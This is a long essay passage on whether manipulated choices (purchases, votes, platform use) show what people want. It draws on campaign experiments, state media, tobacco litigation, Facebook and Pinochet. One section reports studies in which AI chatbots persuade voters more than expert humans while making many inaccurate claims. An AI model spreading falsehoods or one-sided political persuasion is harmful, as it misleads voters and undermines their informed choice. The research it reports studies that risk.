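For many other products, there is better evidence of what customers want than the payment. If a kettle is easy to return, keeping it is better evidence that the customer wants it than buying it was. A Prime member who orders something every week probably wants to belong, but one who has paid for a year without ordering anything may not know she is a member. For an app that people find hard to put down, the limits they set in the morning are at least as good a guide to what they want as the minutes they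 spend on it at night. Identifying a market trap requires asking people what they would choose together, because records of individual purchases show only that each person prefers to buy as long as everyone else does.

Firms therefore manipulate fewer purchases than Galbraith feared, and they do the most damage where customers can't easily notice or undo a mistake. Even there, we can usually find out what customers want without having an expert decide for them. For example, the participants who refused the identity-theft plan when they had two plain buttons knew that they didn't want it.

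## How far do governments and campaigns change what voters want?

Schumpeter thought that voters were much easier to influence than shoppers, so television advertising might win votes even though it has surprisingly little effect on soup sales. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he wrote that political groups can shape the will of the people and, "within very wide limits", even create it. He concluded that what we observe in politics is largely "not a genuine but a manufactured will". If he was right, election results mostly reflect what the parties have persuaded voters to want, and it would be odd to treat them as the voters' instructions to the parties.

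Schumpeter thought that politicians manufacture the popular will by the methods of commercial advertising. They repeat an assertion until people believe it, build up pleasant or unpleasant associations, and avoid anything that might make people think critically. They also select the facts that help them, which Schumpeter called "an attempt to lie by speaking the truth". The half-truths in the trade referendum fit this description well. He thought these methods work better in politics because voters get less feedback than customers. In his example, a picture of a pretty girl can't sustain sales of a bad cigarette in the long run, but he saw no equally good safeguard against a bad policy.

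Schumpeter's cigarette was a poor example. Smokers could soon tell whether a brand tasted bad, but they took decades to learn what it did to their lungs, and it sold well in the meantime. If anything, this supports his general point, since the effects of many policies also take a long time to become clear. But he had no measurements of how far anyone could sway voters. Researchers now have many, and the size of the effect varies greatly with how much voters hear from other sources.

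### When both sides campaign

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reviews 40 field experiments and similar studies of American campaigns and adds nine new experiments. In a typical experiment, a campaign sends a leaflet to, phones or visits a random selection of the voters it hopes to persuade, and researchers later compare whom the contacted and uncontacted voters support. The best estimate was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate the evidence allowed was one in 175. The nine new experiments tested visits in person, which were expected to work best, and also found an average effect of about zero.

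These results can't be explained by opposing campaigns cancelling each other out, though that may happen across the country. The other side doesn't know which voters were randomly selected for a visit, so it can't reply to them alone. If visits changed votes, the voters who got one would vote differently from those who didn't, even if both groups had heard plenty from the other side. Kalla and Broockman argue instead that voters have already learned from the news what they care to know about the candidates, and that most then follow their party. Americans' views on issues now match their party loyalties more closely than they used to, so a campaign has fewer facts that would make someone switch.

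The exceptions fit this explanation. Campaigns that contacted voters months before an election often changed their minds, but the effect had faded by election day. Contact also worked better on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. It raised support by about three percentage points. The trade referendum is therefore probably easier to manipulate than a general election.

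Television advertisements also have small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week the researchers showed a random sample of Americans either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, and then asked them about the candidates. Among 34,000 people, the average campaign advertisement changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers found little sign of larger effects among particular voters or from particular kinds of advertisement.

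Participants in those experiments had agreed to watch, but viewers at home can leave the room. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertisements in a real election by comparing vote shares across precincts, and again found a small effect. The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* describes research by Vavreck and others which found that television advertisements have a somewhat larger effect in less prominent contests, such as elections to the House of Representatives. This is presumably because voters hear less about those candidates from other sources.

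Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election found little effect on users' political views. Academics ran them with Meta, which owns both platforms. In one, they paid a random group of users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. This had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or how favourably people saw the candidates. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. In another experiment, they removed political advertisements from people's feeds and detected no effect on what people knew or which candidate they liked. In others, they changed how the platforms ranked posts or how much people saw from like-minded sources, which altered what people read much more than what they thought.

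All of these experiments changed what some individuals saw for a few weeks or months while the rest of the country carried on as usual. We can't learn from them what American politics would be like if Facebook had never existed, or how people became Democrats or Republicans in the first place. A defender of Schumpeter could say that party loyalty is itself the manufactured will, and that campaigns achieve little because parents, churches, newspapers and earlier campaigns have already shaped voters' loyalties. But if those loyalties resist everything a well-funded campaign tries, nobody seems able to change them at will.

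### What targeting adds

A campaign with a small average effect could still have a large effect on a few people if it knew who they were. Microtargeting means using personal data to choose which voters get a message and to fit the message to them. It sometimes works, as it did for Working America, the canvassing organisation that took part in the nine new experiments. Working America ran trials early in the campaign to find out which kinds of voters responded to a visit, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading* that in one state this brought it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition.

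That is a large gain, but the method found persuadable voters only in some elections, and few campaigns can afford the trials. Even a lot of data about people wasn't enough to predict who would respond. So the campaigns in the trade referendum may have got less for their money than their data firms had promised. The half-truths could still have done damage, since a leaflet can mislead people without being targeted at them.

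Campaigns can also try to change who votes. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that studies of average effects often find none, and describes a large field experiment in which social media campaigning did not change overall turnout but did change it in particular groups. If a campaign persuades its opponents' supporters that voting is pointless, those supporters may still want what they wanted before but not act on it, like the subscribers who can't face the telephone call.

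### When one side controls the news

The evidence is very different where voters have few sources of news. In *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011), Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied the Russian parliamentary election of 1999. Only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. Once the researchers controlled for measurable differences between towns, whether a town got the signal had little to do with its politics. They estimated that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the main opposition parties' vote by 6.3 points.

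The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so towns with and without NTV may have differed in ways the researchers missed. NTV also wasn't neutral, and its owner had political interests. The result shows that a second channel mattered a great deal, but not that its viewers were better informed about everything.

German radio is a second example. Maja Adena and colleagues found in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) that while the Weimar government was broadcasting its own political news, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in places with radio access. Once Hitler was chancellor and his party controlled the broadcasts, radio helped the Nazis. Their later antisemitic propaganda was most effective where antisemitism had been common for generations and backfired where it had been rare, so even a government that controlled all broadcasting couldn't make people believe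 whatever it liked.

Censorship may need less active persuasion than propaganda. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. To encourage some of the students to look, the researchers gave them quizzes with prizes for answers they could find on a blocked news site. These students kept reading foreign news after the quizzes ended. They came to know more about censored events, trusted their government less and were more pessimistic about the Chinese economy.

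The students had apparently not known there was much worth looking for. The president's viewers may be in the same position. An opposition newspaper might change few votes by reporting the clinic closures on its website, because people who think they already know what is going on have no reason to visit the site.

Controlling the news can have larger effects than campaigning against a rival. A campaigner adds one message to the thousands a voter hears anyway, while a government that controls the news decides what most of those messages are. In a competitive election, a voter who hears a half-truth may also hear the other half, and she knows that both campaigns are one-sided. Viewers of government-controlled news can't allow for facts they don't suspect exist. Persuasion fades quickly, but this matters less when the same broadcaster can renew it every evening.

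For the same reasons, comparing NTV's 8.9 points with the one voter in 800 does not show that Russians are more gullible than Americans. The Russian figure measures the effect of having a whole television channel, while the American figure measures the effect of one more leaflet, call or visit. Schumpeter's claim is therefore plausible for a country where one side controls the news, and much less plausible for a general election that both sides contest.

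### Arguing with an AI system

Canvassers can answer voters' objections, which leaflets can't, but they can only visit one home at a time. AI chatbots can hold a separate conversation with every voter at once, and they seem to be good at it.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI language models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated how far they agreed with a statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. One of OpenAI's models shifted their agreement by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

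The researchers also varied how the models argued. Instructing them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to moral values worked less well, and personal information about the participant added less than half a point. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI persuades by finding each person's weakness.

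But models that supplied more facts also got more of them wrong. Across all conditions, about 81% of their claims were accurate. When the most persuasive model was told to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods don't seem to be why it was persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Telling another model to invent evidence made it less accurate but no more convincing.

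*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues that tested conversations about real elections. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, more than a typical political advertisement achieves, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. In Massachusetts, where the model argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than ten points. As with leaflets and visits, people were easier to persuade on a policy question than in a contest between well-known parties. The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland, and found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones,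 though all had instructions to stick to the facts.

### AI against expert persuaders

In June 2026 some of the same researchers published a preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), that compared AI with skilled people. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged typed messages with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The tournament winners and debaters could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and had paid time to prepare.

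The table gives the change in agreement on ten British policy questions, in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

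For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have said in their place. They narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. The slower AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of people and AI systems, those that made more claims changed more minds. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore think AI's advantage lies mainly in how much information it can supply. The evidence for this is good but not conclusive, because slowing the AI changed the length and timing of its messages as well as the number of claims.

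AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the last experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers usually work face to face, though, so they may have been less persuasive than usual when typing.

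The effects on opinion mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations had also become undetectable. Still, an effect of nearly two points from one conversation, typically ten months earlier, is more than most campaigning achieves. That lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants had only given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

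### Is this manipulation?

Changing someone's mind isn't the same as manipulating her. Suppose a participant opposes a new railway because she thinks nobody would use it, and a chatbot gives her accurate passenger figures from a similar line. If she changes her mind, her new opinion is better evidence of what she wants than her old one. A chatbot that gives people a lot of information seems to change mainly their beliefs about what a policy will do, and those beliefs can become more accurate.

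But the figures may be wrong, and participants were bad at noticing. In the 2026 experiments, people were about as likely to think they had been lied to whether or not the persuader made many inaccurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so liars apparently did about as well as honest advocates. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the truth will win because people recognise it.

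A chatbot instructed to argue for one side may mislead even if it says only true things. Whether this is manipulation depends partly on what the listener understands about the chatbot's aim. According to Nature Asia, participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so they could discount what it said, as a juror discounts a defence lawyer's argument. Someone who asks an apparently neutral assistant about a referendum, and isn't told that the answer is one campaign's case, has less reason to be on guard.

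Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two could be reasonable ways to change one's mind. The third is a flaw in reasoning, and a campaign that knowingly exploited it could meet Christiano's condition for manipulation. The 12.9 points of persuasion therefore include an unknown amount of manipulation. Researchers could estimate that amount by correcting the false claims, supplying the best arguments from the other side, and asking people again.

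### From paid conversations to elections

Participants in these experiments were paid, and the typical conversation in the 2026 experiments on policy lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long without being paid. In an election, how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign in the trade referendum has a chatbot that wins over one in ten of the people who talk to it, but only one voter in fifty talks to it. The campaign gains two votes for every thousand voters. A broadcaster that reaches nine voters in ten and wins over only one in a hundred of them gains nine.

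Opponents can also reply. If both sides of the referendum have equally good chatbots, a voter may hear a strong case for each, and she might even end up better informed than she would have been from their leaflets. The experiments on policy tested only one side's case, so they provide little evidence about the effect after a week in which the voter also hears from the other side, newspapers and relatives.

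Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. But there seems to be no published field experiment from the 2026 elections that measures how many votes these conversations change. Until there is one, the much smaller effects that Lin and colleagues found for presidential candidates are a better guide to a general election than the 12.9 points. Even those smaller effects came from people who had agreed to chat.

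The larger danger may come from assistants that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run them don't have to compete for voters' attention as a campaign does. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best AI, the companies that build it could still favor one side by deciding which positions it will argue for. If most voters came to rely on one or two assistants, and those assistants favored the same side, a country with free elections and a free press could start to resemble one where a single side controls the news. Voters could still look elsewhere, but they might not, since hardly any of the students in Beijing who were given access to the uncensored internet used it until someone gave them a reason to.

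## How do firms and governments use the claim that people chose?

Firms can avoid blame, and governments can claim a mandate from voters, by citing choices they helped to produce. A streaming service that makes cancelling difficult can charge a forgetful subscriber every month and, if she asks for a refund, reply that she agreed to the terms and was free to leave. A president who controls the broadcasters can answer questions about closed clinics by saying that the voters have just re-elected him.

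In the sixth chapter of *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, Harari accuses technology firms of using both slogans in this way. When critics blame a firm for spreading lies or hatred, it answers that it only gives customers what they want and obeys the law. It argues that customers who disliked the service would leave, and voters who disliked it would get the law changed. Harari objects that these firms shape what customers want and lobby hard against new laws. He adds that customers and voters know far less about the technology than the firms do, so putting up with it hardly shows that they approve. In his 2018 essay he worried that others would know our feelings better than we do. *Nexus* raises a different problem, because someone could know her own feelings perfectly and still not know what a recommender system does with her data.

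Customers' ignorance alone doesn't make it wrong for a firm to say that they chose. Hardly any passengers know what keeps an aircraft in the air, yet an airline can fairly say that they chose to fly. It couldn't fairly say so if it had hidden a crack in the wing. How a firm uses its knowledge therefore matters more than how much more it knows than its customers.

In passages collected in *Select Quotes from Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus* (2025), Harari gives Facebook's engineers and executives some of the blame for the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, and says that technology firms ignored repeated warnings. The reviewer in Philosophics' *Reflections on Chapter 6 of Harari's Nexus* is therefore unfair to the book as a whole in complaining that its treatment of social media reads like "an indictment of the masses" and neglects the institutions behind the trouble. A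 better criticism is that Harari also gives the algorithms themselves some of the blame, if only 1%. Executives might welcome this, because an algorithm can't resign or pay damages for its share.

### The cigarette companies' two freedoms

Long before social media existed, cigarette companies were telling people that smokers had chosen to smoke. In *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) found that the companies rarely spoke of "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". They used this phrase to mean liberty in public relations, but in court they used it to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. According to SourceWatch's *Personal Responsibility*, Philip Morris spent $60 million in 1991 and 1992 on touring a copy of the Bill of Rights around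 America.

The argument worked well in court. Daynard and Gottlieb write in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim* that American tobacco companies won nearly every case smokers brought against them from the 1950s to the mid-1990s, largely by blaming the smoker. Rose Cipollone of New Jersey, for example, started smoking at 16 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury found that the manufacturer Liggett should have warned her of the dangers before 1966, when warnings on packets became compulsory. But it also found her 80% responsible for her illness, so her family got nothing on that claim. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 on another ground, but an appeal court overturned the award.

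Tobacco companies relied on the legal doctrine of assumption of risk, under which someone who knowingly and voluntarily faces a danger can't claim compensation for it. But they had worked to keep smokers from meeting either condition. In 1954 they told the readers of some 400 newspapers that there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, and for decades afterwards they told the public that the question was open while telling juries that everyone knew the risks. In 1980 an employee of the Tobacco Institute, their lobby group, passed on a lawyers' warning that the companies could not defend continued smoking as "free choice" if the smoker was "addicted". In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public about the dangers and addictiveness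 of smoking, and had designed cigarettes to keep people addicted. About 90% of smokers in the United States, Canada, Australia and Britain want to quit and regret having started, according to *Identifying misleading corporate narratives*.

The two conditions of the legal doctrine suggest a more general test for anyone who cites other people's choice in his own favour.

- Did he control the options they had?
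- Did he control what they knew about them?
- Did he control what it cost them to refuse?

Every seller has a little control over people's options, their information and how hard it is to refuse. A baker decides what to bake and what to say about it, but his customers can taste the bread and walk to another shop. So we should also ask whether people would probably have chosen differently if the seller had used his control differently. If so, he can't use their choice as an excuse. Cigarette companies informed people badly and made smoking hard to give up, but they limited people's options less, since nobody had to start smoking.

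Other industries have used the same defence, some with better reason than others. *Corporate practices and health* describes how car makers avoided stricter regulation by insisting that the driver was the problem. This was fair to say of drivers who speed, but manufacturers decided whether cars had seat belts. Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had a weaker case. *Pills and the damage done* recounts that a member of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, wanted the company to "hammer on the abusers" and called them the culprits. In 2007 an affiliated company pleaded guilty to marketing the drug as less addictive than other painkillers.

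### Clegg's shopping basket

Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs and communication, made a more moderate case for the company in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). He complained that critics portray users as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". In a passage that SmartCompany reprinted, he compared the news feed to a dinner that you shop for and your partner cooks, because you choose your friends, pages and groups, and Facebook's algorithm decides how to present what they post. City AM's *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* reports that he urged readers not to take refuge in "the false comfort that we have simply been manipulated by machines all along".

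Clegg didn't put all the responsibility on users. He admitted that the algorithms were too opaque, and he wanted elected institutions to write new rules for the internet. DT Next's *People need to make peace with machines, says Nick Clegg* quotes his view that there were "deeper and more complex societal forces at play" than algorithms. In the experiments around the 2020 election, changing the ranking of posts hardly changed people's views, which gives him some support.

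His comparison of Facebook to a partner cooking dinner is less convincing. A partner gains nothing if you sit at the table until midnight, but Facebook sells advertising and earns more the longer you stay. It also shows people advertisements and suggested posts they didn't ask for. In a passage copied out in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari cites an estimate that algorithms auto-played 53% of all the videos people watched in Myanmar, and he concludes that people weren't choosing what to see. That goes a little too far, since viewers can scroll past, but watching a video that started by itself is poor evidence of wanting to see it.

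On the day the essay appeared, Facebook announced that users could override the ranking and see the newest posts first. In one of the 2020 experiments, researchers moved some users to such a feed, and those users spent much less time on the platform. The default Facebook chose therefore had a large effect on how long people stayed. Clegg could fairly say that users choose the material Facebook ranks, but he couldn't cite the hours they spend on the platform as proof that they like the ranking.

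Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation* and The New York Review of Books both place Clegg's essay in a period when Facebook feared regulation, but his motives don't weaken the comparison. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* rejects the idea of a rational user who makes informed decisions. A critic need not deny that users are rational, because perfectly rational users can still not know how a secret ranking works, and Clegg had admitted that users didn't know enough.

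### What a click is worth

Facebook's page for the essay carries a notice about cookies, the small files that let a company track what people do online. It reads, in part, "By clicking or navigating the site, you agree". A reader who wants to refuse can follow a link to learn about the available controls, but under the notice's terms, clicking that link counts as agreement, so her click is not evidence that she wants Facebook to track her online.

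More elaborate forms of consent have the same weakness when firms write them without expecting anyone to read them. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites she visited. A firm that puts an important fact on page 30 has in a sense disclosed it, but knows that almost nobody will find it there.

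Refusing can also cost money. In late 2023 Meta asked European users either to accept personalised advertising or to pay a monthly fee. The European Commission fined it €200 million in April 2025 because users could not freely choose a version that used less of their data. Charging for a service is acceptable, and a newspaper could probably make the same offer because its readers can buy a different paper. But a student whose friends are all on Instagram can't take them with her if she leaves, so she may accept the tracking without thinking the exchange is fair.

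### Pinochet's three votes

Rulers who control the campaign can obtain consent in much the same way. Augusto Pinochet, the general who seized power in Chile in 1973, held three national votes on his rule. In 1978, after the United Nations had condemned his government's abuses, he asked Chileans in a single question whether they supported him against "international aggression" and affirmed the government's legitimacy. Voters could not reject foreign pressure without also endorsing his government. The ballot paper showed a Chilean flag beside Yes and a black flag beside No. Officially, about three-quarters voted Yes.

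Two years later, 67% of voters approved a constitution that kept Pinochet in office until the end of the decade. There was no electoral roll, parties were illegal, and the country was under a state of emergency. But the constitution required another vote in 1988, on whether he should stay for eight more years. This time there was an electoral roll, the opposition had fifteen minutes of television a night and did its own count, and about 56% voted No. Pinochet left the presidency in 1990. His defeat shows that the earlier results gave him little claim to a mandate, because nobody could tell from them what Chileans wanted. It doesn't prove that he would have lost a fair vote in 1980, since a severe economic crisis in between may have changed people's minds.

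Few autocrats today rely on crudely slanted ballots. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue in *Spin Dictators* (2022) that many now use less open violence than their predecessors and try to convince citizens that they govern well. Such rulers want to be popular and often are, so high approval ratings aren't always the result of fear or fraud. In an earlier study based on Gallup polls from more than 140 countries, Guriev and Treisman found that economic performance affects leaders' approval in autocracies as it does in democracies, so some of the popularity may be earned. Covert censorship was also associated with higher approval, but approval was lower where citizens recognised the censorship. These are correlations, and angry citizens may be quicker to notice censorship. Still, they suggest that some of the support depends on people not knowing how the ruler obtained it.

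The president who controls the broadcasters is a ruler of this sort. He can truthfully say that most voters wanted him, since they could safely have chosen his rival, but not that they approved of his record on clinics, because he kept it from them.

Even honest elections give winners a weaker mandate than they like to claim. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) that an American president can't tell from the vote which of his policies the voters supported, because they had to choose between whole packages. He has no less right to the office, but he has to defend each policy on its merits rather than claim that the voters have already approved it.

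### Are adults responsible for what they choose?

Firms can reasonably argue that an adult who may sign a mortgage, raise children and vote is also answerable for her own smoking or scrolling, and that it is insulting to tell her otherwise. Many smokers agree. In the focus groups described in *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, one said, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." But in another group, when a woman called smoking her own choice, a man told her that she hadn't been able to make a responsible decision because she didn't know what she was smoking.

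Both men may be right. A cyclist who leaves her bicycle unlocked is careless, but her carelessness doesn't excuse the thief, and we can convict him without calling her incompetent. The firms' reply assumes that any responsibility the customer bears is subtracted from the firm's. It is also hard to reconcile with how the cigarette companies behaved, because respecting adults' judgement would have meant giving them the facts they needed. Most Americans who smoke every day also first tried a cigarette before they were 18.

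The reply succeeds where the firm passes the test. If a man of 40 takes up cigars after reading the warnings, or buys an expensive watch he doesn't need, the seller may say that he chose it, and anyone who objects is only disagreeing with his taste. *Tobacco industry messaging around harm* notes that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International used the language of consumer choice to defend their newer products between 2011 and 2021. That defence may be fair for a smoker who switches to something less harmful with accurate information, but not for someone who had never smoked and was told that the product was harmless.

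A firm that fails the test loses its excuse, and a ruler who fails it loses his mandate, but nobody else gains the right to decide. If the president can't claim that misinformed voters authorised him to close clinics, a general who deposes him for misinforming them has no better claim, because nobody voted for the general. Pinochet's opponents had good reason to reject the results of the 1978 and 1980 plebiscites, yet they helped to register millions of Chileans for the 1988 plebiscite rather than conclude that the public was unfit to vote.

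## Can deference be defended without claiming that people know best?

The Chileans who registered voters for the 1988 plebiscite could defend the vote without showing that the public was wise. They could say that everyone was entitled to a vote, or that the country needed a peaceful way to get rid of Pinochet. Manipulation doesn't defeat these reasons just by making people judge badly, but it can defeat them in other ways, and some kinds of manipulation do much more damage than others.

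### An equal say

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about justice but still need common laws. He argued that majority voting respects all of them because it gives each person's view as much weight as possible while counting everyone's equally.

1. Citizens disagree about what to do together, and they need a single decision.
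2. Each of them has an equal claim to a say in it.
3. Anyone who sets the result aside because he thinks it mistaken gives his own judgement more weight than theirs.
4. So he should accept the result, mistaken or not.

In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff (2014) similarly argues that a person should obey a law because everyone had an equal say in making it, and by disobeying she would fail to respect their equality.

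The president's viewers each had an equal vote, and the count was honest. If an equal say means nothing more than that, his control of the broadcasters did them no wrong as voters. Christiano avoids this conclusion by requiring equal shares of effective power, allowing inequality only where it leaves the less powerful with more power than they would otherwise have. If everyone were fully informed, equal votes and equal rights to speak and stand for office would be enough. In practice, power also depends on being able to reach other people and on understanding politics well enough to pursue one's aims. Christiano compares a vote without this understanding to a car whose owner can't drive and doesn't know where to go.

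Suppose a rich man pays for a misleading leaflet that persuades a thousand voters to switch sides. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other, so the margin changes by 2,000, as it would if he had cast 2,000 extra ballots. A columnist who persuades a thousand voters to switch with accurate figures changes the margin just as much. But the leaflet leaves its readers with less power than before, while the columnist's readers are better able to pursue their own aims, so Christiano could defend her influence as an inequality that benefits the less powerful.

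Christiano uses a model derived from Downs to explain why some people are more exposed to such leaflets than others. In the model, everybody collects information until looking further is unlikely to be worth the effort. Someone hunting for a flat, for example, stops when the next viewing is unlikely to turn up anything much better. But she can't guess what more information would be worth unless she already knows something, and people get that initial knowledge without having to search for it, at school, from friends or at work.

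The model has two groups, who mix mostly among themselves. Employers, including lawyers and other professionals, have to understand law and politics to do their work, so they pick up good information, share it with each other, and get practice comparing conflicting sources. Employees do simple jobs, have no union and follow orders, so they and the people they talk to learn little about politics at work. They rely on television, social media and whatever catches their attention. The gap then widens, because people often need to know something about a subject before they can see what they are missing.

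Everyone in the model is equally clever, and Employees may recognise their own interests perfectly well, but they know less about how politics affects those interests. Most campaign money comes from the richest tenth of the population, who tend to like redistribution less than poorer voters do. The rich therefore have the means and a motive to mislead Employees, who are badly placed to notice. On this account, manipulation is a use of power that only some citizens have.

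Christiano cites research which found that union members know more about economic questions than other people in the same jobs, and that politicians' usual bias towards the wealthy does not appear in districts with many union members. He concludes that workers need more power at work, through unions or a say in running the firm, partly because it would make them harder to fool. He calls his account "extremely speculative", and the evidence on manipulation is mixed. Mild dark patterns worked especially well on people with less education, but the experiments with advertisements from the 2016 campaign found little sign that the advertisements affected some voters more than others.

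If both campaigns in the trade referendum were equally misleading, voters on each side had an equal say. But there was still an inequality between the people who wrote the leaflets and the people who had only leaflets to go on, and having leaflets from both sides doesn't reduce it. It matters less if voters could easily find the missing facts elsewhere. The president's viewers could not, and one man decided most of what they knew about him. Equality never gave much reason to defer to purchases, including those from the streaming service, because the rich have more to spend.

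### Getting rid of bad rulers

Schumpeter had a low opinion of voters, but he didn't think democracy depended on thinking well of them. He defined it as a system in which leaders compete for votes. The philosopher Philip Pettit notes in *The what, the why and the how of democracy* (2025) that political scientists of all persuasions have long used some version of this definition. Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that we should ask how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who ought to rule. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in 1999 that opposition leaders are more likely to turn to violence when they have no peaceful path to power.

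People who hold power are tempted to abuse it and to keep it. Elections let the public remove them without bloodshed, but only if everyone accepts the result, including those who think the voters chose badly. This is a good reason to defer to the result even if most voters can't tell a good policy from a bad one.

The political scientist Samuel Bagg develops this defence most fully in *The Power of the Multitude*. He thinks critics of voters have so far won the argument about competence, and he doesn't contest it. He worries about state capture, in which a faction uses the state for its own ends at other people's expense. Every government tries to entrench itself, but one that may lose the next election has reason not to tamper with the courts or the electoral rules, because its opponents could soon do the same to it. An organised opposition can also resist such tampering, and some officials,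 lawyers and journalists believe in the rules for their own sake.

Leaders whom nobody can vote out have to rely on the last of these restraints. Bagg makes this objection to Daniel Bell, a political theorist who proposes a much reformed version of China's system, with leaders chosen on merit. Political merit is such a vague standard that the people at the top can promote their allies and call them the most able. Tests for voters are dangerous for a similar reason, because a party with a narrow majority could choose an educational qualification that suited its supporters and turn a brief lead into a lasting one.

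Voters don't have to know much for this argument to work. Matsusaka's results suggest that fear of being voted out seldom makes legislators obey voters, but Bagg's case holds as long as rulers fear being voted out enough to leave their rivals a way to return to power.

The president who controls the broadcasters could still lose an election, which limits what he can do. He couldn't close the clinics everywhere, because people would notice that their own had closed. But voters can't punish him for what happens out of their sight.

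Shaping what voters value may protect him even better. *Avoiding Capture*, a review of Bagg's later book *The Dispersion of Power* (2024), explains that leaders who influence what widely shared identities mean to people can set the terms on which voters judge them. Some of the president's viewers learned from his broadcasts to value order above all else, and they now judge his record by that standard. Theories of autonomy could not settle whether to discount their votes. But someone who cares about accountability needn't decide whether those values are really the viewers' own, because a president who sets the standard for judging his record is likely to meet it whatever he has done.

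He may not even need to own the broadcasters. In Volts' *The cure for misinformation is not more information or smarter news consumers*, Bagg argues that reliable institutions for finding out the truth still exist, but people have stopped trusting them. As a result, according to a post on the Blog of the APA (2025), the truths these institutions establish "no longer constrain those in power". If a president's supporters trusted only him, he could keep their support even if every newspaper reported the closed clinics.

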